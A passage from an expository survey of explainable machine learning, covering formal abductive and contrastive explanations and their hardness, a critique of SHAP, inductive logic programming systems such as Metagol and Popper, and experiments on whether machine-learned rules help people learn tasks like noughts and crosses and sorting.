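| Larger images of digits (784) | 6 layers, 8 neurons each | 20 | 9,171 s | 2,513 s |

In the best case, bound propagation cut the time by 89 per cent, to about two seconds per image. But it slowed the process for several of the smaller networks, and the last network in the table still needed about two minutes per image. Solving took only 0.13 of that network's 2,513 seconds, so a faster solver would hardly help. The rest of the time must go to the surrounding work, such as computing ranges and rewriting inequalities for 784 pixels. None of the networks had more than about a hundred neurons, whereas image classifiers in everyday use have millions of weights, so these results are far from covering them.

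Better software may not make all of these problems easy, because some are inherently hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises what theorists have proved for different kinds of model. For a decision tree, a program can find one AXp in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. To test a set of fixed features, it only has to check whether any branch that agrees with them ends in another class. Finding the *smallest* AXp of a tree is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast in every case. For neural networks, finding the smallest AXp is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and theorists expect such problems to stay hard even with an instant solver for NP problems. Finding the smallest CXp is easier, taking polynomial time for trees, though it is still NP-hard for networks. Theorists have found similar hardness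 for ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees.

Explanations can be shorter if the guarantee only has to hold for, say, 95 per cent of inputs, but this can make them harder to find. Suppose a model refuses only people who have a mortgage and no savings, and all four combinations of mortgage and savings are equally common. The model approves an applicant who has both. With nothing fixed, the chance of approval is 75 per cent. Fixing her mortgage lowers it to 50 per cent, and fixing her savings as well raises it to 100 per cent. The deletion algorithm relies on a guarantee never getting stronger when a feature is freed, but these partial guarantees can. Finding even a minimal set of this kind is NP-hard for decision trees.

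Bassan and colleagues proved that explanations are much easier to compute when they average over many inputs. If a fixed dataset stands in for the input space, a program can find a minimal set of features for such an explanation in polynomial time, even for a neural network. This could help someone auditing a whole model, but a refused applicant wants the reasons for one decision, and those remain hard to compute.

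### The case against SHAP

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue in *The Explanation Game* that SHAP scores, which average a feature's effect over every order of adding the features, can mislead even when calculated exactly. A feature that belongs to no AXp can get a high score, and one that settles the prediction by itself can get zero.

Létoffé and colleagues show this with a model of two yes-or-no features:

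| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), with output 1. The output is 1 whenever *x*₁ is 1, so {*x*₁} is the only AXp and *x*₂ is irrelevant. SHAP uses the average output, which is 0.75 over all four rows, 1 over the rows where *x*₁ is 1, and 1.25 over the rows where *x*₂ is 1. Adding *x*₁ first raises the average from 0.75 to 1, and adding it second lowers it from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so *x*₁ scores 0. Adding *x*₂ first raises the average by 0.5, and adding it second changes nothing, so *x*₂ scores 0.25, the mean of the two changes.

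The same thing happens in a three-feature classifier with classes numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. The only relevant feature scores 0, while the two irrelevant ones score 0.083 and −0.5. Averaging class numbers is itself a problem, because the numbers may be just labels and renumbering the classes can change the scores.

Marques-Silva and colleagues say openly that they designed these models to make SHAP fail. They and others have since found the same fault in smooth models, where a small change to the input makes only a small change to the output, so the fault does not depend on sudden jumps. These examples don't show how often SHAP goes wrong on models that people use in practice. On the loan model above, SHAP ranks the features sensibly if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, scoring the man's income at 0.46 and his other two features at 0.08 each.

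Defenders of SHAP, whom Létoffé and colleagues quote, point to its record in science and business and to the more than 34,000 citations the original paper had received by May 2025. The critics answer that popularity can't establish rigour. They are right, but a useful record would be some evidence for SHAP if somebody had tested the explanations and not just published them.

A better defence is that SHAP has a different purpose, which is to divide up the difference between this output and the average output. In the two-feature model, that difference is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Dividing it up doesn't require giving every irrelevant feature a zero. This defends the arithmetic, but not how people usually read the scores. Someone who sees that *x*₁ scored 0 will conclude that *x*₁ didn't matter, even though it settled the output.

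The critics propose keeping Shapley's rule but replacing the expected output with a value of 1 for any set of features that guarantees the prediction and 0 for any set that doesn't. An irrelevant feature then always scores 0. In the two-feature model, *x*₁ scores 1 and *x*₂ scores 0. In the loan model, when features are added one at a time, the man's income completes a guarantee in four of the six possible orders and each of the other two features does so in one, so the scores are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same calculation in 1954 to measure the power of voters, giving a group the value 1 if it could win the vote.

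Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected scores with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of ranking overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for iris flowers and about 0.7 for another small dataset, but close to zero for images of digits. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation".

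Their tool also checks guarantees against only a sample of inputs when the model is complex. In an image with 784 pixels, the exact values of a few pixels may match no other image in the sample. Those pixels pass the test, but that doesn't guarantee the same prediction for new images that share their values. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that SHAP is wrong on images, because the scores used to judge it may also be wrong.

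### Prototypes, confidence and users' own questions

An AXp for an image is a set of pixels, which few people could make sense of. Soria and colleagues instead look for guarantees among the similarity scores that a prototype network computes before it chooses a class. Their simplest method lists the scores one at a time, from the highest down, until the class is certain. It assumes that every unlisted score could be anything from zero to the lowest score on the list.

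In the penguin example, photo A scored 8 for the royal penguin's beak, 3 for the emperor penguin's neck patch and at most 2 for anything else. If the list contains only the beak, every unlisted score could be as high as 8. In the worst case, the emperor penguin would get 216 and the royal penguin 120, so the beak score alone doesn't guarantee the prediction. If the list also includes the neck patch, no unlisted score can exceed 3. The emperor penguin would then get 81 in the worst case and the royal penguin 95, so the prediction is guaranteed. The explanation is now "a strong royal beak, and not much else", which doesn't fit photo B because its neck patch scored 7.

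This check needs only simple arithmetic and no solver, so it works on networks of realistic size, but the explanations can get long. For correctly classified images, the average explanation listed about 9 scores for handwritten digits, 12 for cars, 68 for pets and 217 for birds. A second method uses geometry. If a region of the image is close to one prototype, and that prototype is far from another, the region can't be very close to the other prototype. On one set of small photos, this cut the average explanation from 37 items to 7, but on birds it needed 671 pairs of region and prototype, and for the misclassified birds all 98,000.

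Soria and colleagues conclude from these sizes that prototype networks need far more evidence for a decision than the few prototypes they usually display. That seems partly right, but the method also allows combinations of scores that perhaps no real image would produce, and ruling those out could shorten the explanations. A very long explanation may still be a useful warning that the prediction is wrong.

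An AXp that guarantees the class can also hide how unsure the model is. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes a small model that adds the outputs of two decision trees and predicts the species *Iris setosa* when the total is negative. For one flower, a petal width of 1.9 is an AXp. At that width, one tree always gives −2, but the other gives −3 or −1 depending on petal length, so the total is −5 or −3. The standard conversion turns these totals into 99.3 and 95.3 per cent confidence in *setosa*. The AXp therefore guarantees only that confidence is at least 95.3 per cent.

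Chagas and colleagues change the deletion algorithm so that the solver finds the least confident prediction among the inputs that keep the fixed features. A feature stays free only if that worst case meets a threshold chosen by the user. They tested this on larger tree models. In one case from a dataset about people's incomes, the model's confidence was 98 per cent, but an AXp with five features guaranteed a confidence of only 51 per cent. A different set of six features guaranteed 89 per cent.

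For one class of emails in a spam dataset, the average guarantee rose from 52 to 89 per cent as the average explanation grew from 13 to 19 of the 57 features. In about a third of those cases, the researchers also found a stronger guarantee without using more features. These percentages are the model's own confidence, which may be misplaced.

The methods so far generate the solver's queries automatically. Laura State, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini built REASONX so that users can write their own queries as constraints. It works on decision trees, because each branch is already a list of conditions, such as "income ≥ 35" and "debt < 3", which a constraint solver can combine with the user's constraints.

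Suppose a decision tree approves applicants who earn at least £35,000, or who earn at least £28,000 and owe less than £3,000. It refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £5,000. If she asks what would get her approved, the solver can return both sets of conditions. If she adds that her income can't change, the only remaining option is to reduce her debt below £3,000. She can add more facts and preferences, and ask for the closest solution that satisfies them. This is more like the conversation Miller described than a fixed explanation is. For other kinds of model, REASONX needs a tree that approximates the original, and its answers are then certain only for that tree.

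### Impossible applicants and long lists

A proof covers a specified input space, which usually lets every feature vary independently. For example, a model might approve a 40-year-old applicant who has spent 20 years in her job. When the program lets her age vary, the solver may find that the model would reject a 15-year-old with 20 years in the job. The program will then keep age in the explanation because of this impossible case. Ignatiev and colleagues list several methods that exclude such cases with domain constraints, which are rules about which inputs are possible. Some programs learn these rules from data.

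An AXp's guarantee still holds if the constraints are left out, because a set of features that guarantees the prediction for all inputs also guarantees it for the possible ones, although a smaller set might have been enough. CXps are less safe, because the only input that changes the prediction may be impossible. An applicant could then be told that her result depends on a change nobody could make.

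An input space that is too small is more dangerous. The network in the bound propagation example prefers its first class only when *a* is greater than *b*, so *a* = 0.7 settles the prediction because *b* is assumed never to exceed 0.5. If *b* reaches 0.8 in use, the guarantee no longer holds. The formulas must also match the software that runs the model. Soria and colleagues found that standard programming libraries make noticeable errors when computing distances, so they sometimes had to widen their bounds.

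Even a correct proof may not help a person much. An AXp fixes exact values, so an explanation that includes an income of £30,000 doesn't cover someone who earns £30,500. The explanation may also be too long to keep in mind. Bassan and colleagues cite studies in which explanations in the form of conditions helped people predict a model's output better than additive scores did. A person can probably use two or three conditions this way, but probably not 19 conditions about an email. Dropping some would make the list easier to read, but the remaining conditions would no longer guarantee the same result.

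## How can a program learn rules that people can read?

A solver can prove which features determined a network's answer, but the proof may list more conditions than anyone can use. Another approach is to learn short rules instead, so that the model is its own explanation. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that learns logical rules which, together with background knowledge, account for the examples. These rules are interpretable by design, at least when there are few of them and the reader knows what their predicates mean.

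An ILP problem has three parts. The background knowledge *B* contains facts and rules that the program may use. The positive examples *E*⁺ are statements that should follow, and the negative examples *E*⁻ are statements that should not. The program looks for a set of rules *H* such that

*B* and *H* together entail every statement in *E*⁺ and none in *E*⁻

Suppose *B* contains two facts, *parent(ann, bob)* and *parent(bob, cat)*. The positive example is *grandparent(ann, cat)* and the negative example is *grandparent(ann, bob)*. The program might start with a rule that has one condition:

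*grandparent(X, Y)* if *parent(X, Y)*

The capital letters are variables and can stand for anyone. If X is Ann and Y is Bob, the rule makes Ann the grandparent of Bob, which is the negative example. It also misses the positive example, because Ann is not Cat's parent. Reversing the condition to *parent(Y, X)* avoids the negative example but still misses the positive one. The program therefore needs a second condition and a third variable:

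*grandparent(X, Y)* if *parent(X, Z)* and *parent(Z, Y)*

If Z is Bob, both conditions hold for Ann and Cat. Ann has no child who is Bob's parent, so the negative example doesn't follow from the rule. The rule also covers people who were not in the examples. If someone adds that Cat is Dan's parent, the rule implies that Bob is Dan's grandparent. Most other learning methods use tables, and a table of people has no natural column for "a child of Ann who is a parent of Cat".

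Storing *grandparent(ann, cat)* as a new fact would also solve the problem, but it would apply to nobody else. Designers therefore restrict the rules that a program may consider, for instance by banning the names of particular people, and many programs then look for the shortest solution. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes choosing these restrictions as one of the main problems that keep ILP from wide use. The restrictions have to be tight enough to keep the search from taking too long, but not so tight that they exclude the right answer.

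Chemists used ILP in the early 1990s to compare drugs. According to one learned rule, drug A is more active than drug B if B has nothing attached at two positions on the molecule and the groups attached at a third position meet four conditions, such as A's group being less flexible than B's. A chemist can compare this rule with what is already known about the molecules, while a patient can follow its logic but will probably learn nothing from it.

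### Templates, failures and weights

The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of predicates and conditions. In two experiments in *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020), the program had about a million rules to choose from in one and about 10¹⁶ in the other. Search methods differ mainly in how they avoid testing most of the possible rules.

Meta-interpretive learning uses templates, which researchers call metarules. The "chain" template is "*P(X, Y)* if *Q(X, Z)* and *R(Z, Y)*", where *P*, *Q* and *R* are blanks for predicates. A program named Metagol fills in the blanks by trying to prove the positive examples:

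1. Take *grandparent(ann, cat)* and try to prove it from the background facts or from rules already learned. Neither is enough.
2. Match it to the first part of the template. *P* becomes *grandparent*, and the program now has to prove *Q(ann, Z)* and *R(Z, cat)*.
3. Look for facts that fit. *parent(ann, bob)* makes *Q* the parent relation and Z Bob, and *parent(bob, cat)* then makes *R* the parent relation too.
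4. Save the completed template as a rule and go on to the next positive example. When all of them have proofs, test the rules on the negative examples, and go back to try other choices if one of those follows.

Metagol looks for a solution with one rule, then two, and so on, so the solution it finds has as few rules as possible. But someone has to choose the templates, and without a suitable one Metagol can't learn the grandparent rule. Cropper and Dumančić consider Metagol unsuitable when the user knows little about what the solution will look like.

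Cropper and Morel's program, Popper, needs no templates. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by refuting hypotheses. The program generates a set of rules, tests it, and uses each failure to exclude related sets. Adding a condition can't make a rule apply to more cases, so if a rule misses a positive example, every version of it with more conditions misses that example too. Adding a rule to a set can't remove conclusions, so if a set entails a negative example, every larger set that contains it does too. The one-condition grandparent rule misses a positive example and entails a negative one, so after one test Popper can discard both the versions with more conditions and the larger sets that contain the rule.

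Cropper and Morel illustrate this with the task of learning to find the last letter of a word. The positive examples are "a" for *laura* and "e" for *penelope*, and the negative examples are "m" for *emma* and "e" for *james*. There are eight candidates. "Take the first letter" gets neither positive example right, so Popper drops it and two candidates that add conditions to it. "Take the second letter" gets both positive examples right but also gives "m" for *emma*, so Popper drops it and two candidates that add further rules to it. The third candidate Popper tests, "reverse the word and take the first letter", passes, so it needs only three tests.

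In their basic form, both programs reject a rule because of a single bad example. Differentiable rule learning instead gives every candidate rule a weight. Cropper and Dumančić describe the score of a conclusion as the sum of the weights of the rules that entail it. Training adjusts the weights, much as in a neural network, until positive examples score high and negative ones score low.

Suppose the one-condition grandparent rule has weight *w*₁, the two-condition rule has weight *w*₂, and both weights start at 0.5. The two-condition rule gives the positive example a score of 0.5, and the one-condition rule gives the negative example the same score. The total squared error is *w*₁² + (1 − *w*₂)², so training lowers *w*₁ towards 0 and raises *w*₂ towards 1.

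Suppose the two-condition rule applies to ten pairs of people, and a clerk has wrongly recorded one of them as a negative example. An exact learner would reject the correct rule. A learner that uses weights would minimise the error, 9(1 − *w*₂)² + *w*₂², by setting *w*₂ to 0.9, so it would keep the rule. The facts can also be uncertain, with any value between 0 and 1. ∂ILP, a well-known system of this kind, has worked with images of handwritten digits.

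However, such a system needs a weight for every candidate, so it can learn only short programs, such as two rules with two conditions each. The result may also be hard to read if several weights end near 0.5, because the model is then a blend of rules, and printing only the heaviest would not explain it faithfully. If the weights end close to 0 or 1, someone can print the rules with high weights and ignore the others.

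### Paying for each extra rule

Cropper and Dumančić call it a common misconception that ILP needs weights like these to cope with mislabelled examples. According to *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022), bad data usually leads to extra rules that cover only the bad examples. One remedy is to have the program minimise the number of predicates in its rules plus the number of examples they get wrong. The grandparent rule contains three predicates, counting its conclusion. A second rule of that length would add 3 to this total, so it is worth adding to fix ten errors but not to fix one.

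In *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025) count the bits needed to send the rules and then the examples in a message. In their illustration, the possible examples are the digits 0 to 9. The digits 2 and 5 are positive examples, 3 is a negative example, and the proposed rule accepts prime numbers. All three examples are among the four prime digits. There are four ways to choose three of those digits, so identifying the examples takes 2 bits. If the rule accepted all ten digits, there would be 120 ways to choose three, and identifying the examples would take about 6.9 bits.

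This part of the cost penalises rules that accept too much. It matters most when there are no negative examples, because a rule that accepts everything then makes no errors. Sharma and colleagues report that their method does about as well as an earlier one on noisy data and better when examples are few or mostly of one kind. A better measure of quality doesn't solve the problem of search, though, because the exact cost is hard to minimise. To compare exact costs, they generated many random programs and picked the best.

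### Inventing a predicate

If the background knowledge contains *mother* and *father* but not *parent*, a program needs four grandparent rules, for the mother's mother, the mother's father, the father's mother and the father's father. In predicate invention, the program creates a new predicate and learns its definition too:

*grandparent(X, Y)* if *inv(X, Z)* and *inv(Z, Y)*
*inv(X, Y)* if *mother(X, Y)*
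*inv(X, Y)* if *father(X, Y)*

This version uses three rules and seven predicates, while the longer one used four rules and twelve predicates. Shorter programs are easier for a computer to find, but they may not be easier for people to read. A reader has to work out that *inv* means "parent", and some invented predicates have no everyday name. For example, Metagol can remove the first four items from a list by inventing a predicate that removes two and using it twice.

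A program also has to decide when to invent a predicate, how many arguments to give it and whether to keep it. Metagol uses templates for some of these decisions. When no known predicate fits a blank in a template, the program can put a new one there, and the template fixes its number of arguments.

### Who supplies the predicates?

Even with predicate invention, a person must still supply the original predicates, and critics of ILP often object to this. Research on noughts and crosses shows how much the choice of predicates matters. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) compares two programs that learned the game. MIGO started with predicates for legal moves, won boards and drawn boards. It learned to define a winning move by what the opponent could not do next, which led to rules that refer to other rules several levels down.

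The other program, MIPlain, had an extra predicate that counts a player's pairs, meaning lines with two of that player's marks and an empty third square. One of its rules is to make a move that leaves X with two pairs and O with none. A person would give similar advice, but the researchers had provided the idea of a pair. They have to be selective about which predicates they supply, because irrelevant ones make the search longer. Cropper and Dumančić add that people often need a PhD in ILP to use the tools.

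Language models may be able to do some of this work. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose predicates for nine kinds of poker hand, from one pair to a royal flush. They disguised the hands as trains, with cards as cars, so that the models could not just recall the rules of poker. A program in Prolog, a logic programming language, ran each predicate on some examples and returned the results, which the language model could use to revise its proposal. Aleph, an established ILP program, then learned rules from both the original predicates and the invented ones.

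Without a language model, Aleph learned six of the nine concepts when every card had a fixed position, and needed ten rules for one pair because there are ten ways to choose two positions from five. Without fixed positions it learned none. The average results for seven language models, each with 45 attempts, were:

| Method, without fixed positions | Correct rules learned |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0 of 9 concepts |
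| Language model proposes predicates, no checking | 58% of attempts |
| Language model criticises its own proposals | 73% |
| Prolog tests the proposals | 80% |
| Prolog tests them, but the model cannot reuse earlier predicates | 67% |

Aleph's score of zero is a weaker baseline than it looks. Aleph failed on "one pair" because it lacked a predicate for saying that two cards were different, which a person could have added by hand. The effect of checking is better evidence. One model's score rose from 31 to 93 per cent with Prolog's tests, while another's fell from 62 to 49 per cent when it relied on its own critique.

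The language models also gave predicates readable names. For the poker hand "one pair", a model created *has_duplicate_rank*, which is true if two different cards have the same rank, and Aleph learned that any hand with a duplicate rank is one pair. This rule fits the examples but would also accept a full house, because the negative examples were all hands that rank below one pair, and none of those contain a pair. Because the rule is readable, a person can spot the mistake. All these results come from one small card game, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a growing number of predicates may distract the model.

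### Pictures and text

Images are harder because they do not contain predicates. In *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Belle quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's objection that hand-made methods worked for painted blocks under fixed lighting but did not scale up to real-world vision. Belle replies that logic doesn't have to be limited to true and false. A network's outputs can serve as degrees of truth, and two statements joined by "and" can take the lower of their two values. If a network gives "this is a cube" 0.6 and "this is red" 0.4, then "this is a red cube" gets 0.4. Rules can then use what the network recognises, but the network still has to recognise it correctly.

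*Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model that accepts images as well as text. The model lists facts about each example and generates possible rules. The method keeps only the form of these rules as templates, so a person doesn't have to choose them. For example, if the model wrongly generates "dogs are blue", the method turns this into the template "? are ?", which Metagol may fill in as "cats are yellow". If no rule fits, the method queries the model about the facts again, one at a time.

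Peng and colleagues tested this on computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. The training images contained misleading patterns that were absent from the test images, such as large cubes always being grey. The combined method classified 81.9 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 51.6 per cent when the same language model answered directly. Replacing Metagol with Popper reduced accuracy to 46.7 per cent, and a third ILP program ran out of time. NEUMANN, a neuro-symbolic system, reached 97.4 per cent with pretraining but only 68.2 per cent without it. Language models can therefore reduce the manual work considerably, but the pretrained NEUMANN was still much more accurate.

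The combined method also relies on the language model at the end to score how well each remaining rule matches the images. Metagol can prove that a rule fits the listed facts, but not that those facts match the images.

### Rules for an existing network

Rule extraction fits readable rules to a network that has already been trained, so a bank, for example, can keep the network it has. The rules are therefore a post-hoc explanation. Some methods derive them from the network's weights. Suppose a neuron has three yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 2, and switches on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 3. One active input gives 2 and two give 4, so the neuron switches on exactly when at least two of the three inputs are active. But a network has many neurons that depend on one another, and a complete set of such rules can be as hard to follow as the weights.

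Other methods, such as Trepan, use only the network's answers. When too few real examples reach a branch of its decision tree, Trepan makes up more that meet the branch's conditions and runs them through the network. An ILP program can extract rules in a similar way, using the network's answers as its positive and negative examples.

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules and the network give the same answer, preferably measured on cases not used to fit the rules. It differs from accuracy. Suppose a network is right about 900 of 1,000 new applicants, and the extracted rules agree with it on 950. The rules could be right about between 850 and 950 applicants, depending on whether they differ from the network where it was right or where it was wrong. Rules that correct the network's mistakes make better predictions, but they don't explain those mistakes.

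As in forward simulation, high fidelity can be easy to reach when most answers are the same. If a model approves 90 per cent of applicants, the rule "approve everyone" has 90 per cent fidelity but explains no refusals. It is therefore better to report fidelity separately for approvals and refusals, and for groups of applicants whose cases might be unusual.

Rules can match a network's decisions on every past record without reflecting how it makes them. The rule about renting, for example, matched a network that looked only at income. Testing both on made-up applicants who earn little but own their homes would show the difference, because the network would refuse them and the rule would not.

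## Do machine-learned rules help people understand a task?

Testing extracted rules against a network can show whether they match it, but not whether people learn from reading them. In the 1980s, Donald Michie thought that a learning program should also be able to teach, and he distinguished three levels of machine learning. Weak machine learning gets better at a task as it sees more data. Strong machine learning also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can interpret. With ultra-strong machine learning, people who study the program's output also do better on new cases than people who learn from the examples alone. A neural network that scores loan applicants is weak in this sense, however accurate it is. An ILP program is strong because it outputs rules that people can interpret, but an experiment is needed to find out whether it is ultra-strong.

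The field mostly dropped Michie's idea for a practical reason, according to Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-strong machine learning*. Accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not, so later definitions of machine learning tended to mention only accuracy, which favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. Muggleton and colleagues gave comprehensibility a definition that researchers could test, and later studies turned it into a subtraction:

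explanatory effect = accuracy of people who studied the machine's explanation − accuracy of people who learned alone

Both groups study their material briefly and then answer new questions without looking back at it. If people with the explanation get 80 per cent right and those with only the examples get 65 per cent, the effect is +15 percentage points. A negative effect means that the explanation did harm, although researchers need a statistical test to rule out chance in either direction. Since the questions are about the task, a helpful explanation would score well even if it misdescribed the model.

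Muggleton and colleagues reported the first positive result. Their participants had to learn a relational concept, one that depends on how things are connected, as "grandparent" does. The participants could not work out the concept from examples, but they applied it correctly once they had the definition that an ILP program had learned from examples. Some concepts therefore seem to be hard for people to discover but easy to understand once stated.

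### The Island Game

Ai and colleagues wanted to know whether a machine's explanation could also make people worse at a task. They used the rules MIPlain had learned for noughts and crosses, translated into English with some adjustments by hand. They first tested Imperial College undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers on the ordinary game, and found no consistent effect. They thought the adults knew the game too well to improve much and the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

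So the researchers disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which has nine territories on three islands, each territory with one or more resources. A player wins by holding all three territories on an island, or three territories with the same resource. The islands replace three parallel winning lines, such as the rows, and five resources replace the other five. The best strategy is therefore unchanged, but the researchers expected fewer people to recognise it.

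Participants first chose a move in 15 positions. They could win five of these in one move, five in two, and five in three. They then practised on nine positions, choosing between two moves each time and finding out which was right. One group also saw text and coloured highlights, based on MIPlain's rules, that explained the right move and how the wrong one would play out. Finally, everyone faced rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 positions.

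MIPlain has a separate strategy for each kind of position:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, create two pairs and leave the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair and has no immediate win, so the other pair wins the game.
- To win in three moves, create one pair, let the opponent block it, and then make the two-pair move.

The researchers analysed the 58 of 90 online participants whose first scores were close to the average, 29 in each group. Explanations made no significant difference when people could win in one move. They helped with two-move wins (p = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 3 per cent of such experiments). With three-move wins, both groups started at the same level, but people who saw explanations did worse afterwards (p = 0.005). A further experiment with students at Bamberg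 was too small to be conclusive, because only nine had middling first scores and only two of those learned alone.

Some participants also described the strategy behind moves they had made. The researchers graded these answers from 0, for remarks such as "Follow the instructions", to 4, for an account of why the move works. Among participants who had seen explanations, Bamberg students described two-move wins well in 9 of 23 answers, compared with 2 of 37 for the online participants. No one in any group described a three-move win well. People who could describe a strategy well usually also chose the right move. But the online results suggest that an explanation can improve people's moves even if few of them can state the rule.

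### How much can a person take in?

Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window" to explain how machine-learned rules can both help and harm understanding. The window sets limits on the size of the rule space and the mental effort needed to apply the rules.

The rule space contains every set of rules that a learner might have to consider. Suppose that each rule follows one of *m* templates and has a conclusion and up to *j* conditions. If *p* predicates can fill these 1 + *j* places, there are *m* × *p*¹⁺ʲ possible rules. For a strategy with *n* rules, the size of the space is

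(*m* × *p*¹⁺ʲ)ⁿ

A rule in the Island Game follows one of four templates, has at most two conditions, and draws on two predicates, one for making a move and one for counting pairs. That makes 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules, so there are 1,024 possible strategies with two rules, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven. According to the first half of the conjecture, an explanation does harm if the space it comes from is too large for the group of learners to search.

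The mental cost is a count of the symbols that a person would have to process while applying a strategy. In one example, X holds the top left, top middle and centre squares, and can win by taking the bottom middle. The cost of finding that move is:

1. 12 units for the question "What board can I reach from here in one move?" The predicate *move* costs 1, the present board costs 10 (1 for the predicate that represents a board and 1 for each square), and the unknown new board costs 1.
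2. 21 units for the answer, which contains *move* and two complete boards.
3. 1 unit for confirming that the answer is true.

The total is 34. By the same method, counting X's pairs on a board takes 13 units, 10 of them for the board, so the two pair checks in the two-move strategy take 26. Someone who has never heard of pairs must imagine the opponent's replies and look for a winning move after each, so many more moves count toward the total. According to the second half of the conjecture, an explanation can't help unless its strategy takes fewer units than one that uses only the basic knowledge needed to play. The researchers used MIGO's strategy, which has no predicate for pairs, as that baseline.

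| Position | Rules in MIPlain's strategy | Size of rule space | Cheaper than MIGO's strategy? | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | 1 | 32 | No, same cost | None found |
| Win in two moves | 2 | 1,024 | Yes | Helped |
| Win in three moves | 7 | 34 billion | Yes | Harmed |

All three results fit the conjecture, but the evidence for the limit on rule space is partly circular. The researchers set the limit from how much of the strategy participants could describe in the same study, concluding that the online group could handle strategies of two rules and the students four. Any limit from two to six would have fitted just as well, because no strategy in the experiment had three to six rules. An early ILP program for chess endgames allowed about seven rules per definition, give or take two, based on a well-known estimate of short-term memory, and the harmful strategy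 would have met that looser limit.

Besides differing in the number of rules, three-move wins require players to look further ahead than the other wins do, and their explanation is longer. It is unclear why the size of the search should matter when the explanation supplies the rule and nobody has to search for it. A stronger test would fix a group's limit in advance and then teach strategies of different lengths for equally difficult positions.

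The cost limit has even less support, because it rests on finding no effect for one-move wins. With 29 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. A simpler reason explanations would not help here is that anyone who has read the rules already knows that a complete line wins. The unit count is also questionable, because it counts every square as if the player had to remember it, although the board was on the screen. The results show that explanations from the same program can help with one part of a task and harm performance on another, but they do not show where the limits are.

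### Merging before sorting

If seven rules are too many to learn at once, teaching them in stages might help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this idea with merge sort, which combines single items into sorted pairs and then merges the sorted groups until the whole list is in order. The list 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1 first becomes the pairs 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3. Merging the first two pairs gives 2–4–5–6, and merging that with 1–3 gives 1–2–3–4–5–6. An ILP program that had already learned to merge needed three rules for sorting, while one that started from scratch needed five. The researchers expected people to benefit from learning to merge first, too.

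Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two fruits at a time. Half learned merging before sorting, and the others learned sorting first. In each half, some people saw explanations of merging based on the program's rules, while the rest found out only which answers were correct. Nobody saw an explanation of sorting. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed results from the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were near the average, which left 19 or 20 in each of the four groups. A perfect order scored 1, and other answers scored less the further their items were out of place. For example, 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 scored 0.66.

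People who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting, so the rules did not meet Michie's standard for ultra-strong learning. The evidence for the cost limit was again the lack of a significant effect. The limit had predicted that explanations of merging would not help, because the learned rules contained only the basic steps that merging requires.

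Memory could partly explain the effect of lesson order. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who had learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had practised merging between their sorting lesson and the test. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not completely remove such effects.

They also compared the order in which each person weighed the fruits with the comparisons made by 24 sorting programs. The table shows the strategy whose use grew most in each group. Quick sort picks one item and divides the rest into lighter and heavier ones. Insertion sort adds items one by one to a sorted row, and dictionary sort does the same but finds each item's place by repeatedly halving the row.

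| Lessons | Strategy that grew most | People who used it at least once, practice → test | Share of attempts, practice → test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, with explanations | Quick sort | 7 → 13 of 20 | 17.5% → 23.8% |
| Merging first, no explanations | Merge sort | 2 → 9 of 20 | 2.5% → 10.0% |
| Sorting first, with explanations | Dictionary sort | 4 → 10 of 20 | 5.0% → 13.8% |
| Sorting first, no explanations | Insertion sort | 7 → 18 of 19 | 18.4% → 24.3% |

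Ai and colleagues describe the increased use of merge sort as a rediscovery by people with no programming background. The increase occurred in a group that had seen no explanations, so the machine-learned rules can't have caused it, although the same team wrote in a later paper that the explanations supported it. Counting the people who used each strategy also makes the changes look larger than they were, because the test had eight questions and the practice only four, giving people twice as many chances to use a strategy at least once. The number of people using insertion sort more than doubled, while its share of attempts rose by only six percentage points. Merge sort's share of attempts grew fourfold, but only to 16 of 160.

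The researchers see more promise in the group that had explanations and learned merging first. Its quick-sort attempts scored 0.83 on average and its other attempts 0.73 (p = 0.043). The researchers suggest that the explanations helped people adopt a better strategy. But in the group that learned merging first without explanations, attempts that did not resemble merge sort also scored 0.83. Quick sort may have looked better in the group with explanations only because that group's other attempts were poor.

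### When a language model writes the lesson

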